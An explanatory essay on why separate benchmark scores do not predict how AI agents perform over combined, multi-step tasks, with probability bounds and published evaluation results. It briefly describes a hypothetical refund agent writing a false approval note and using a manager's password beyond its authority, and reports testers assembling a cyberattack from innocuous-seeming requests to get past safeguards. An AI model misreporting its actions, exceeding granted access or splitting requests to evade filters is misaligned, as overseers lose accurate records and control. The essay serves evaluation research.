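# When tests of single judgments do and do not vouch for their combinations

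## What does it mean to test the parts and deploy the combination?

Developers commonly test artificial intelligence systems by giving them questions or short tasks and counting the acceptable results. A benchmark is a test of this kind with fixed tasks and scoring, so that people can compare systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes benchmarks as measures of what a system can do (its capabilities) or what it is inclined to do (its tendencies).

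Many benchmarks consist of isolated tests, each of which scores one judgment or one short task. The language model answers each prompt from a fresh start, so nothing carries over from one question to the next.

A growing share of real use involves agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools. An agent searches a database, sends a message or issues a payment, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. The software around the model, its harness, supplies the context, tools, memory and any checks. Casper and Mindermann highlight that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can act directly on their surroundings and the systems they connect to. An agent's work almost always depends on a combination of judgments, and good scores on the separate judgments may or may not be strong evidence of how well the combination will work.

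### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Under the shop's policy, customers may return a purchase within 30 days of delivery. A member of staff has to decide exceptions, such as faulty goods or a recalled product. The agent may pay out up to $200 per request on its own authority, and after each request it logs what it did.

Before launch, the shop tests four judgments separately, with a thousand invented cases for each:

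- Is the purchase within the return period?
- Does an exception apply?
- Is the amount within the agent's authority?
- Does the agent report truthfully what it did?

Every test case starts with no history and supplies correct facts. The agent scores 99% on all four tests, and the shop deploys it. Deployment then combines the judgments in three ways.

One combination is a conjunction, in which the agent pays only if the purchase is in time, no exception applies and the amount is within the limit. A single wrong "no" blocks a payment the shop owed, but the agent makes a wrong payment only if it misses every condition that fails. A $900 claim on something bought last year is both late and over the limit, so the agent has two chances to catch it. A $40 claim on day 34 is only late, so the agent has one.

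Another is a conditional, where the agent escalates a case to a member of staff if an exception applies. Here the average score can hide a failure to recognize exceptions. If only 10 of the thousand test cases contain an exception, an agent that never recognizes one still scores 99%, and it will never escalate anything. The conditional also means that the agent decides on payment only for the cases it did not escalate, which may differ a lot from the cases in the test of amounts.

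The last is a sequence. The agent handles fifty requests in one session and keeps notes that become inputs later. Suppose that at request 7 it notes "supervisor approved exception" when the supervisor has only received the question. At request 31 the same customer writes again, and the agent treats its note as fact. Its reasoning at request 31 may be faultless, given the note. The isolated tests could not expose this problem because the shop gave the agent correct facts in every one.

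The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) tests a similar job. In its retail part, an agent gets tools for reading and changing a database of orders and a written policy on matters such as returns, while a language model plays the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a later study of the same benchmark, describes the scoring as a strict conjunction, in which an agent that breaks any policy rule gets zero even if the customer got what they asked for. The original paper is more careful, noting that a full score may be necessary for a good episode without being sufficient. The agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires and still get a full score, so even a test of the whole job can miss a fault in how the agent did it.

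### Why the whole can differ from its parts

The simplest reason is that a combination has more chances to fail. An agent that mishandles 1 request in 100 averages one error in every two sessions of fifty requests. Its error rate per request is the same, but the shop counts a session as a success only if the agent handles every request correctly.

That average doesn't show how the errors are distributed across sessions, which depends on whether they are statistically independent. If they are, about 40% of sessions will contain at least one error. Suppose instead that the errors share a cause. One supplier writes its delivery dates in an unusual format, the agent misreads all of them, and that supplier's customers fill one session in a hundred. Every judgment in that session is wrong, and the other ninety-nine sessions have no errors. The isolated error rate is 1% in both cases. A shop that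 wants as many error-free sessions as possible should prefer errors with a shared cause, while a shop that mainly wants to avoid a disastrous session should prefer independent errors. The product baseline, which predicts the success rate of a whole run by multiplying the success rates of its stages, assumes independence.

Both of these effects leave the judgment itself unchanged, but in practice it may change too. At request 40, the agent answers the question about the return period with thirty-nine earlier requests, its own notes and perhaps messages from an insistent customer in its context. Because this input differs from the one in the isolated test, the error rate may also differ. If it does, the 99% measured in that test no longer applies.

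Some published figures suggest that this matters, though they do not measure it cleanly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, reports two kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. On single prompts that might indicate risk, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.3% of the time. In longer conversations, where another model played a user with a specified persona, aims and tactics, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases, plus or minus 14 points. Both results are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the conversation figure rose to 94%.

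If errors are independent, the larger number of replies could explain the drop from 99.3% to 60% by itself only if each conversation had more than seventy replies. But a simulated user who presses the model is also harder to handle than a single prompt, and "appropriate throughout" is a stricter standard than "harmless". We therefore cannot tell from the gap how much the model's judgment changed, if at all. Anthropic's policy experts provide more direct evidence. They read transcripts from many subject areas and found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A single-prompt test cannot reveal that failure because it ends after one reply. Anthropic adds that these patterns were not pervasive.

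A combination can also have a property that none of its parts has. If one customer submits all fifty requests in a session, each for $190, the agent correctly judges each amount to be within its authority, but the total is $9,500. A human clerk would probably have asked a question by the third request, but the test covered only individual amounts. Casper and Mindermann's companion report on agents quotes a similar concern from OpenAI, that incidents might result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", with no single point of failure in the system's security.

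### Why capability and safety come apart

A capability test checks whether the system can do the whole job, while a safety or alignment test checks whether it behaves acceptably throughout. Errors in the parts affect the results of these tests quite differently.

To handle a refund correctly, the agent usually has to get the date, the exception, the amount and the log entry all right, although the agent or a colleague may catch a mistake before it does any damage. More skill at each part therefore improves the handling of refunds, though less than one would like.

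The share of requests that an agent completes correctly does not measure how safe it is. A safety failure can result from a single wrong part. One false log entry can hide a bad payment even if the other forty-nine entries are true. A safety failure can also occur when no part is wrong, as with the $9,500. Many other errors show only a lack of capability. An agent that turns down half of all valid claims is bad at its job, but it has not exceeded its authority or lied about what it did. Conversely, an agent that uses a manager's password to pay every customer the right amount completes every request correctly but exceeds its authority.

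Some safety tests assess a model's responses in combination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that probe the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* of an attacker's attempts. An average over attempts would be a poor guide, because an attacker needs to win only once. OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation can, so a grader who looked at each message separately could pass every one.

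Anthropic reports a case close to one in which a combination fails although none of its parts is faulty. In ten sessions, outside testers tried to build working cyberattacks with material from Fable 5.1 without revealing the target or overall objective to it. When a request did state the objective, the safeguards blocked it. Six sessions failed. In three of the other four, a weaker model assembled an attack from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had produced. This is only modest evidence of danger, because the weaker model supplied the critical steps and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. But it does show that acceptable answers to separate requests do not limit what someone can build from them.

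### What developers test at the end of 2026

Isolated testing is still widespread, but the leading developers don't rely on it alone. Anthropic runs single-prompt tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, as well as the scripted conversations described above. It also runs an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, in which an investigator model sets up a scenario, plays the user and, in some sessions, gives the tested model real tools on an isolated computer. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra range from a fixed set of adversarial prompts to agentic tasks scored on the model's actions as well as its final response. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, where Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor.

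Academic benchmarks have moved the same way. *LPS-Bench* (2026) sorts agent safety tests into those that ask questions about static dialogues or records, those that examine tool use, and those that follow long tasks. The first kind provides useful catalogues of risk but does not directly test whether an agent stays safe while it works. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), from researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, scores each run as a whole and covers more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns each.

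The isolated tests are worth keeping because they are far more precise about the narrow thing they measure. Anthropic's margin of error on self-harm was about a third of a percentage point for single prompts, against 14 points for conversations. Isolated tests can also cover more languages. The single-prompt tests ran in seven, whereas most of the audit sessions were in English.

The longer tests also have gaps, and the developers are fairly open about them. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of very long runs and of several agents working together. Its alignment tests also focus more on the model itself, under a variety of harnesses, than on particular products. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a note to its card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Casper and Mindermann see consistent gaps between what benchmarks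 suggest agents can do and the real tasks they can do reliably.

None of these tests covers a particular shop's refund policy. Casper and Mindermann leave that to the deployer, who has to set release criteria for the agent's intended context and decide how much autonomy to grant. They also warn that an agent which retains information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. A shop that tested its agent with no stored notes would have to test it again after notes had accumulated.

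## What do separate pass rates imply about getting everything right?

If the refund agent's four scores of 99% hold up in use, which is a generous assumption, the agent gets all four judgments right on between 96% and 99% of requests. To narrow that range, the shop would need to know how often the errors fall on the same request, and it can't learn this from four tests that use separate sets of cases.

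Statisticians call the chance that one judgment is right, taken alone, its marginal probability, and the chance that several are all right their joint probability. Isolated tests estimate marginal probabilities, but the shop depends on joint ones.

### The range that the separate rates leave open

If n judgments have marginal pass rates p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them are right obeys the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which carry the names of the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet:

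max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The bounds have a short proof for two judgments, A and B. Whenever both are right, A is right, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). For the same reason, it can't exceed P(B), which gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows from P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the subtraction removes the overlap that the sum counts twice. No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

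If the agent's pass rates on two kinds of judgment are 95% and 90%, it makes 5 errors of the first kind and 10 of the second in 100 requests. If all 5 fall on requests that also contain an error of the second kind, 90 requests are free of error. If no request contains both kinds, only 85 are. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected share is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Since both extremes are possible, the two pass rates alone cannot give a range narrower than 85% to 90%. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, describes how to construct the extreme cases for any number of events.

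| Judgments | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 95% and 90% | 85% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Four, each at 99% | 96% | 96.1% | 99% |
| Twenty, each at 99% | 80% | 81.8% | 99% |
| Twenty, each at 95% | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

If twenty judgments are each right on 95% of requests, the share of requests with all twenty right could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The twenty 5% error rates add up to 100%, so there could be one error on every request, or all the errors could fall on the same 5% of requests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the guaranteed minimum is zero whenever the average pass rate of n parts is below 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 75% for four parts and 95% for twenty.

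When errors are rare, the product baseline, which assumes independent errors, lies just above the lowest possible figure. Independent errors seldom coincide, so they cause almost as many requests to fail as they could. The baseline is therefore fairly cautious when the error rates add up to only a few percent, but it is not cautious at all in the last row.

The exact formula for two judgments is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Testing B in isolation measures P(B), which the product baseline uses in place of P(B given A). The difference between these two numbers on real tasks can only be found by measuring it.

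### When shared errors are the danger

When errors coincide, more requests are error-free, but this is harmful if B is there to catch A's mistakes, because a mistake gets through when both fail. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the example of two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. They fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, which could be too low by a factor of five. The framework's rule is to use the whole range unless someone has demonstrated independence. That seems right, especially for systems that duplicate each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two instances of one model failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed.

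A second copy of the same model may therefore add much less protection than its own pass rate suggests.

Majority votes have the same weakness. Salako extends the bounds to the chance that at least k of n events occur. Suppose three reviewers are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is 85%. In the worst case, whenever one reviewer errs, exactly one other errs on the same case. The 30 errors per 100 cases then produce 15 wrong verdicts, so the majority is right less often than any single reviewer.

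In tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, the developer hopes the agent will fail. Testers divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it gets through. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that multiplying the success rates can mislead. If one hidden factor, fixed for the whole campaign, decides whether every step works, and it is favorable 1% of the time, then each milestone, tested afresh, has a 1% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes both 1 time in 100.

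The product would be a valid ceiling if 1% capped the success rate after every possible history, including one in which the first step has just worked. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues build their certificates on that assumption and acknowledge that the milestone tests do not check it. Even with the assumption, the conclusion depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Ten failed attempts at each of four milestones support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the completion risk is at most 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

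### Rules that seldom apply

The agent that never recognized an exception could still score 99%, and the same arithmetic applies to any rule with a rare condition. Suppose the rule is "if the product has been recalled, escalate", and 2% of requests concern recalled products. The overall score is a weighted average:

P(right) = 0.98 × P(right, given no recall) + 0.02 × P(right, given a recall)

An agent can therefore score 98% and still fail every case where the rule requires anything. As a statement of logic, the rule holds automatically whenever there is no recall, so the agent gets those 98 points whatever it does.

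If the overall error rate is e and the condition holds in a share c of cases, the error rate within the condition can be as high as e/c, or 100% if e is larger than c. When the condition holds in 2% of cases, an agent that scores 99% overall could still miss half of the recalls, and one that scores 99.9% could miss 5%.

Rules that rarely apply often cover serious situations, such as fraud, medical emergencies or a product that catches fire. If 2% of a shop's 10,000 monthly requests involved recalls, it could miss all 200 and still have a respectable overall score. Combinations of two rare conditions are even harder to test. If each condition holds independently in 2% of cases, both hold in 1 case in 2,500, so a random test of 1,000 cases will probably contain none.

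### Why testing in pairs is not enough

The shop could test judgments two at a time and record how often both are right. This helps, but it doesn't always determine how often all three are right in a group of three.

Two fair coin tosses give two bits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A third bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The possible results are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. For any two of the bits, all four combinations are equally likely, as they would be if all three bits were independent, yet any two bits determine the third.

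If 1 stands for a correct judgment, each judgment is right half the time and each pair is right together a quarter of the time, but all three are never right together. Reversing the third bit leaves the table for every pair unchanged, but all three judgments are now right together a quarter of the time. If the judgments were independent, all three would be right together an eighth of the time. Someone who saw only the pairs couldn't distinguish these three cases.

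The example is extreme because the pass rates are so low. If three judgments are each right 90% of the time and every pair is right together 81% of the time, the chance that all three are right must lie between 72% and 73%. The separate rates alone would leave a range from 70% to 90%, so the pair rates remove most of the uncertainty here. Software testers often try every pair of settings, similarly hoping that faults seldom require three or more conditions at once.

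With more stages and lower pass rates, the remaining gap can be large. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the lowest success rate compatible with measurements of a four-stage agent pipeline, allowing for sampling error. With ten measured pass rates for single stages and pairs of stages, they could certify a success rate of only 24.6%. Four more joint measurements raised the certified rate to 41.2%. They also warn against using a fitted model of how the stages depend on each other to fill the gap. More data reduce the sampling error but not the error in the model's assumed form, so the confidence interval can narrow around the wrong value.

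### When overlapping tables fit together

Suppose the shop has one table showing how often each combination of right and wrong occurs for the date and exception judgments, and another for the exception and amount judgments. The marginal problem is to determine whether such tables extend to a joint distribution over all the judgments. In *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, Jha and Nechita (2024) trace this problem back to work by Hoeffding and Fréchet. The tables may fit no joint distribution, exactly one, or many.

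A joint distribution can exist only if the tables agree where they overlap. If the exception judgment is right 99% of the time in one table and 95% in the other, no joint distribution can fit both. Agreement on the overlap is enough for two tables, but it may not be for three. Jha and Nechita describe three yes-or-no variables, with a table for each pair in which the two variables always differ. Each variable is yes half the time in both of its tables, so the tables agree on every overlap. But if the first variable differs from the second and the second from the third, the first and third must be equal, so no joint distribution fits all three tables.

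The loop causes the problem. In 1962, the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved that if the arrangement of tables is acyclic, agreement on the overlaps guarantees that a joint distribution exists, and that if it is cyclic, some sets of tables that agree on every overlap have a joint distribution and others don't.

*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020), which generalizes the theorem, gives a procedure for telling which arrangements are acyclic. The procedure repeatedly removes any variable that appears in only one table, and any table whose remaining variables all appear in another. If everything is removed, the arrangement is acyclic. A chain of tables for A and B, B and C, and C and D is removed from the ends inward. If a table for D and A is added, the procedure can't start, because every variable appears in two tables and no table's variables all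 appear in another.

For the chain of two tables, one joint distribution that always fits is

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b)

This formula makes A and C independent given B, but it is usually one of many possible answers. Atserias and Kolaitis give an example in which B never varies and A and C are both fair coins. A and C could agree half the time or almost always without changing either table. The answer is unique if B completely determines A or C, but one judgment seldom completely determines another.

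*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), a study of simulated surveys, shows that choosing the convenient answer can lead to error. From a table of questions A and B and another of A and C, the formula predicted that 21.2% of people would give a particular pair of answers to B and C, but the observed share was 28.0%. No one could have detected the error from the two tables, because neither contained information about B and C together.

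If all the tables describe the same AI system on the same population of requests, some joint distribution must fit them, because the system's actual behavior has one. The practical problem is usually finding out which one it is. If no joint distribution could fit the tables, then, sampling error aside, the system's judgments or the mix of cases must have changed between tests.

### The union bound and its price

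The chance that at least one step fails is no greater than the sum of the steps' separate failure rates, however the errors depend on each other. This is the union bound, another form of the lower Boole–Fréchet bound. If each of 100 steps fails at most 1 time in 10,000, the whole task fails at most 1 time in 100, so it succeeds at least 99% of the time.

Assuming independence would hardly relax that requirement, since 0.9999 to the power of 100 is 99.005%. The hard part is showing that the failure rate is so low. If a step's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. By this rule of three, showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000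 failure-free trials. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

Existing benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. A model that passes all 520 has a failure rate below about 0.57%, at 95% confidence. That bound is useful for a single reply, but over 100 replies the union bound allows up to a 57% chance of at least one failure. Kaur argues that such benchmarks can be adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion failure-free runs.

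The rule of three also applies within subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of evidence on drug safety, makes this point about patients of a particular age or sex. A perfect score on a thousand random refund requests bounds the overall failure rate at 0.3%, but only about 20 of those requests involve a recall, so the bound for recalls is roughly 15%. To lower that bound to 1%, the shop needs about 300 recall cases. It can collect 15,000 random requests to find that many, or it can write the cases itself, as long as they resemble real recalls.

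The trials must also come from the situations the agent will meet in use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain that realistic tests should include each class of demand in proportion to its frequency, and offer a correction for tests that do not. In a long task, the trials for step 60 should therefore resemble step 60 of a real run, including the history of the previous fifty-nine steps. Thirty thousand variations on one clean prompt would meet the formula's required number of trials but not its assumptions, because they are neither representative nor independent.

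The 30,000 trials can be a total for the whole task. The union bound uses only the sum of the failure rates, so 300 failure-free trials of each of the 100 steps are enough. Proving the 1-in-10,000 rate separately for every step would take 3 million trials. But 300 failure-free runs of the full task also contain 30,000 steps, and by the rule of three they directly bound the task's failure rate at 1%, without assuming that the prepared situations match the real ones. Isolated testing therefore doesn't reduce the number of steps tested here. It is useful when a task is too long or too dangerous to run 300 times, or when its steps recur in many different tasks. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a bound for a whole software system from failure-free tests of its components for a similar reason, because testing the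 entire system may be infeasible.

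## Do errors on long tasks multiply as independent steps would?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and the job succeeds only if all n steps are right. The agent then completes the job with probability pⁿ. To find how long a job can be before success falls to some target s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use "horizon length", or H, for the step at which the chance of success falls below 50%. If steps are independent, H is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

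| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Step at which success falls below 80% | Step at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 3 | 7 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 23 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 224 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 2,232 | 6,932 |

The usual lesson is that errors compound. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time fails almost two thirds of hundred-step jobs.

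Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula makes small improvements very valuable. When errors are rare, the even-odds horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 139. When they tested how many steps models could execute in a single reply, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, managed 432. If those lengths were even-odds horizons, the models' per-step accuracies would be 99.97% and 99.84%.

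### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Every step has the same success rate.
- An error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
- The agent never recovers from an error.
- The job needs every step.

The product baseline multiplies each stage's own rate, so it doesn't assume equal rates, but it keeps the other three assumptions. Recovery from errors and unnecessary steps raise real success above the product. Errors that share a cause, like the misread dates from a single supplier, usually do too. Real success falls below the product mostly when accuracy drops during the run.

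Sinha and colleagues found that models' accuracy on single turns fell as a very simple task went on. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its runs without error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69. These models answered without reasoning first, and models that did reason lasted much longer.

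Correcting errors along the way improves an agent's capability more than its safety. An agent that calculates the wrong refund can correct it before paying and still handle the request, but it can't undo emailing a customer's address to a stranger, even if it notices the mistake at the next step.

### The horizon residual

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that a low score on a long task is not evidence of a special difficulty with length until it is compared with the score that the separate stages predict. In their example, a coding agent has to make four independent repairs. It succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when tested separately, so the product baseline is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four repairs in 41% of full runs, the number of repairs explains the result. If it completes them in only 10%, the gap of about 31 percentage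 points needs another explanation.

They measure the shortfall with the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Here the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (natural-log units), so the agent does about four times worse than its performance on the parts would predict.

A positive residual means full runs succeed less often than the baseline predicts, and a negative residual means they succeed more often, perhaps because the agent learns from feedback or repairs its own mistakes. A residual near zero means there is no detectable difference between the observed and predicted success rates, though opposing effects may be canceling out.

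The residual is the sum of one term per stage. Each term is the logarithm of the stage's success rate from a prepared checkpoint divided by its success rate in full runs that reached it. In a hypothetical example from Peng and colleagues, the four terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair has the largest drop, from 80% when started from a checkpoint to about 44% in full runs. The problem appears there, but it may have started with an edit during the first repair that broke nothing until the third.

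The residual doesn't identify a cause. The agent in the example may have damaged the code with its earlier edits, lost track of the goal in a long transcript, or failed to check its work. Starting from checkpoints may also have helped the agent, because a prepared start can contain hints about what to do next or come with a fresh budget of time and tokens. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals of opposite sign, in which case Peng and colleagues recommend reporting the range and drawing no firm conclusion.

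Testers can check whether the long transcript is the cause by clearing it periodically, holding everything else fixed, and measuring both the expected and the observed rate again. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carries out their whole procedure. Two coding benchmarks, ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, report much lower scores when agents continue from their own earlier code, but neither combines its separate scores into a prediction for the full run.

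### Chains of up to twenty subtasks

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) made a prediction of this kind, and the agents did much better than predicted. The benchmark tests how well agents use APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data or actions from each other. In one task, a nightly data transfer fails because its access token has expired. The agent has to refresh the token, fetch the live reading and report it with its reference number. To pass, it must leave the simulated system in the right state and return the right answer.

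The benchmark has 241 solo tasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, set in 13 simulated worlds. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models on every task five times, for a total of 44,362 runs. The models passed 92.9% of solo runs. In the nine worlds that the paper treats as clean, they passed 74.4% of chains of 20, while multiplying the solo rates predicted only 41.4%, a horizon residual of about −0.59. For chains of two, the predicted and observed rates agreed to within a tenth of a percentage point, but large differences in individual worlds canceled out.

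The nine "clean" worlds exclude two in which no model ever passed the chain of 20. In those two, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention, although a reference solution does pass, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions or the models are at fault. Including both worlds lowers the observed rate to 60.9%. Excluding chains because every model failed them inflates the observed rate, but it can't explain why that rate exceeds the prediction. Even if the solo rates had predicted certain success in both worlds, the average prediction over all eleven would be only 52%.

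All 19 models score between 85.4% and 92.3% if a task counts as passed when at least one of the five runs succeeds. If all five runs have to succeed, the scores range from 42.2% to 86.1%. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 7 points on this stricter measure, but the observed spread is 44. So these models differ mostly in how consistently they succeed at tasks they can do. Wan and colleagues note that an agent whose actions have side effects can't retry without consequences, so consistency matters for tasks like paying refunds.

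They offer two explanations for the gap between 74% and 41%. One is lenient grading. A chain passes if the answer and state of its last subtask are right, along with any earlier results the grader treats as critical, so the agent doesn't have to get every subtask right. The median successful run of a 20-subtask chain used only 14 tool calls, which suggests agents skip some of the work. Lenient grading could account for the whole gap. A product of 41.4% over twenty subtasks corresponds to a success rate of about 95.7% on each. If only seven of the twenty had to be right and errors were independent, a chain would pass 73% of the time.

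The other explanation is that competence is correlated, so an agent that copes with the early part of a world also tends to cope with the later part. This is plausible, but it can explain less than it seems to. Wan and colleagues estimated the solo rates separately for each model and world, so differences between models or between worlds cannot create the gap. Successes would have to cluster within the runs of a single model in a single world. But the frontier models hardly varied between runs. Their scores for passing all five runs were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their averages, so on most tasks they either passed every time or failed every time. If a model always fails a subtask on its own, a chain that really requires that subtask will fail however correlated the successes are, unless the earlier work makes the subtask easier.

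For the stronger models, then, lenient grading is probably the main reason. Scoring all twenty subtasks within each chain run would show whether it is. The 74% is the success rate on the job as graded, and the chance of getting all twenty subtasks right may be much lower. The 74% is still of interest because many real jobs also contain steps that can fail without the whole job failing.

### Why mixed difficulty defeats the average

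Averaging accuracy over tasks of different difficulty can also make the prediction wrong. Suppose an agent gets 100% of steps right in half of its tasks and 90% in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, on 20-step tasks. But it completes all of the easier tasks and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the harder ones, so its actual success rate is 56%. Errors are independent and accuracy is constant within each kind of task, so the prediction is wrong only because it averages before multiplying.

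When every step within a task has the same success rate p, averaging p across tasks before multiplying can only underestimate the average chance of completing all n steps. The function pⁿ is convex (it curves upward), so the average of pⁿ over tasks is at least as large as the nth power of the average p. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying within each task and averaging afterward.

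The effect can be large. In APIFlow-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini passed 68.5% of its runs. If every task had given it that same chance, it would have passed all five runs on 15% of tasks and at least one run on 99.7%. In fact it passed all five on 42%, and no model passed at least one run on more than 92.3% of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini evidently passed many tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. Difficulty was just as uneven among the long chains. Two of the nine clean worlds accounted for 169 of the 219 failures on chains of 20, and in the other seven the models passed about 92% of such chains.

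Mixed difficulty also makes an agent appear to improve as it goes. In the invented example, 5% of all tasks fail at the first step. By step 20, most of the hard tasks have failed, and about 89% of the remaining tasks are easy. Only 1.1% of the remaining tasks fail at the next step, although the agent is no better at any task than it was at the start.

### Half-lives and time horizons

The same ambiguity affects the best-known measurements of AI on long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon for METR, an independent AI evaluator. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. To estimate it, they timed experts on software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons were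 doubling roughly every seven months.

The figure measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. It also excludes collections of separate problems, for which the product baseline would be most natural. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which presents its current measurements, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

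The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard rate was enough to explain METR's data. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. If it is constant, the agent's chance of success halves each time the task's length, measured in human working time, grows by a fixed amount called the agent's half-life. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, so the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time is again one sixty-ninth of the half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on 39-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of under two minutes.

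The model also accounted for the 50% and 80% horizons doubling at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both. Ord offered the model as a baseline that needed more evidence, and did not claim that the hazard rate was exactly constant.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, in which success at length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The hazard rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, an agent completes about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, where the half-life model predicts 6%. On tasks shorter than that horizon, it does worse than the half-life model predicts. If its horizon is two hours, it reaches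 99% success only on tasks that take a human about six seconds or less.

Ord puts little trust in estimates at such high reliability. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. The data aren't enough to choose between them, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability, the sort of level that much useful work requires.

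Differences in difficulty between tasks may also explain the falling hazard rate, as Ord noted in a footnote to the original proposal. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k at or below 1 could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, provided those rates differ enough. In a simulation of such tasks, the fitted k was 0.53, even though no task's rate fell. Hamilton's fits are therefore compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

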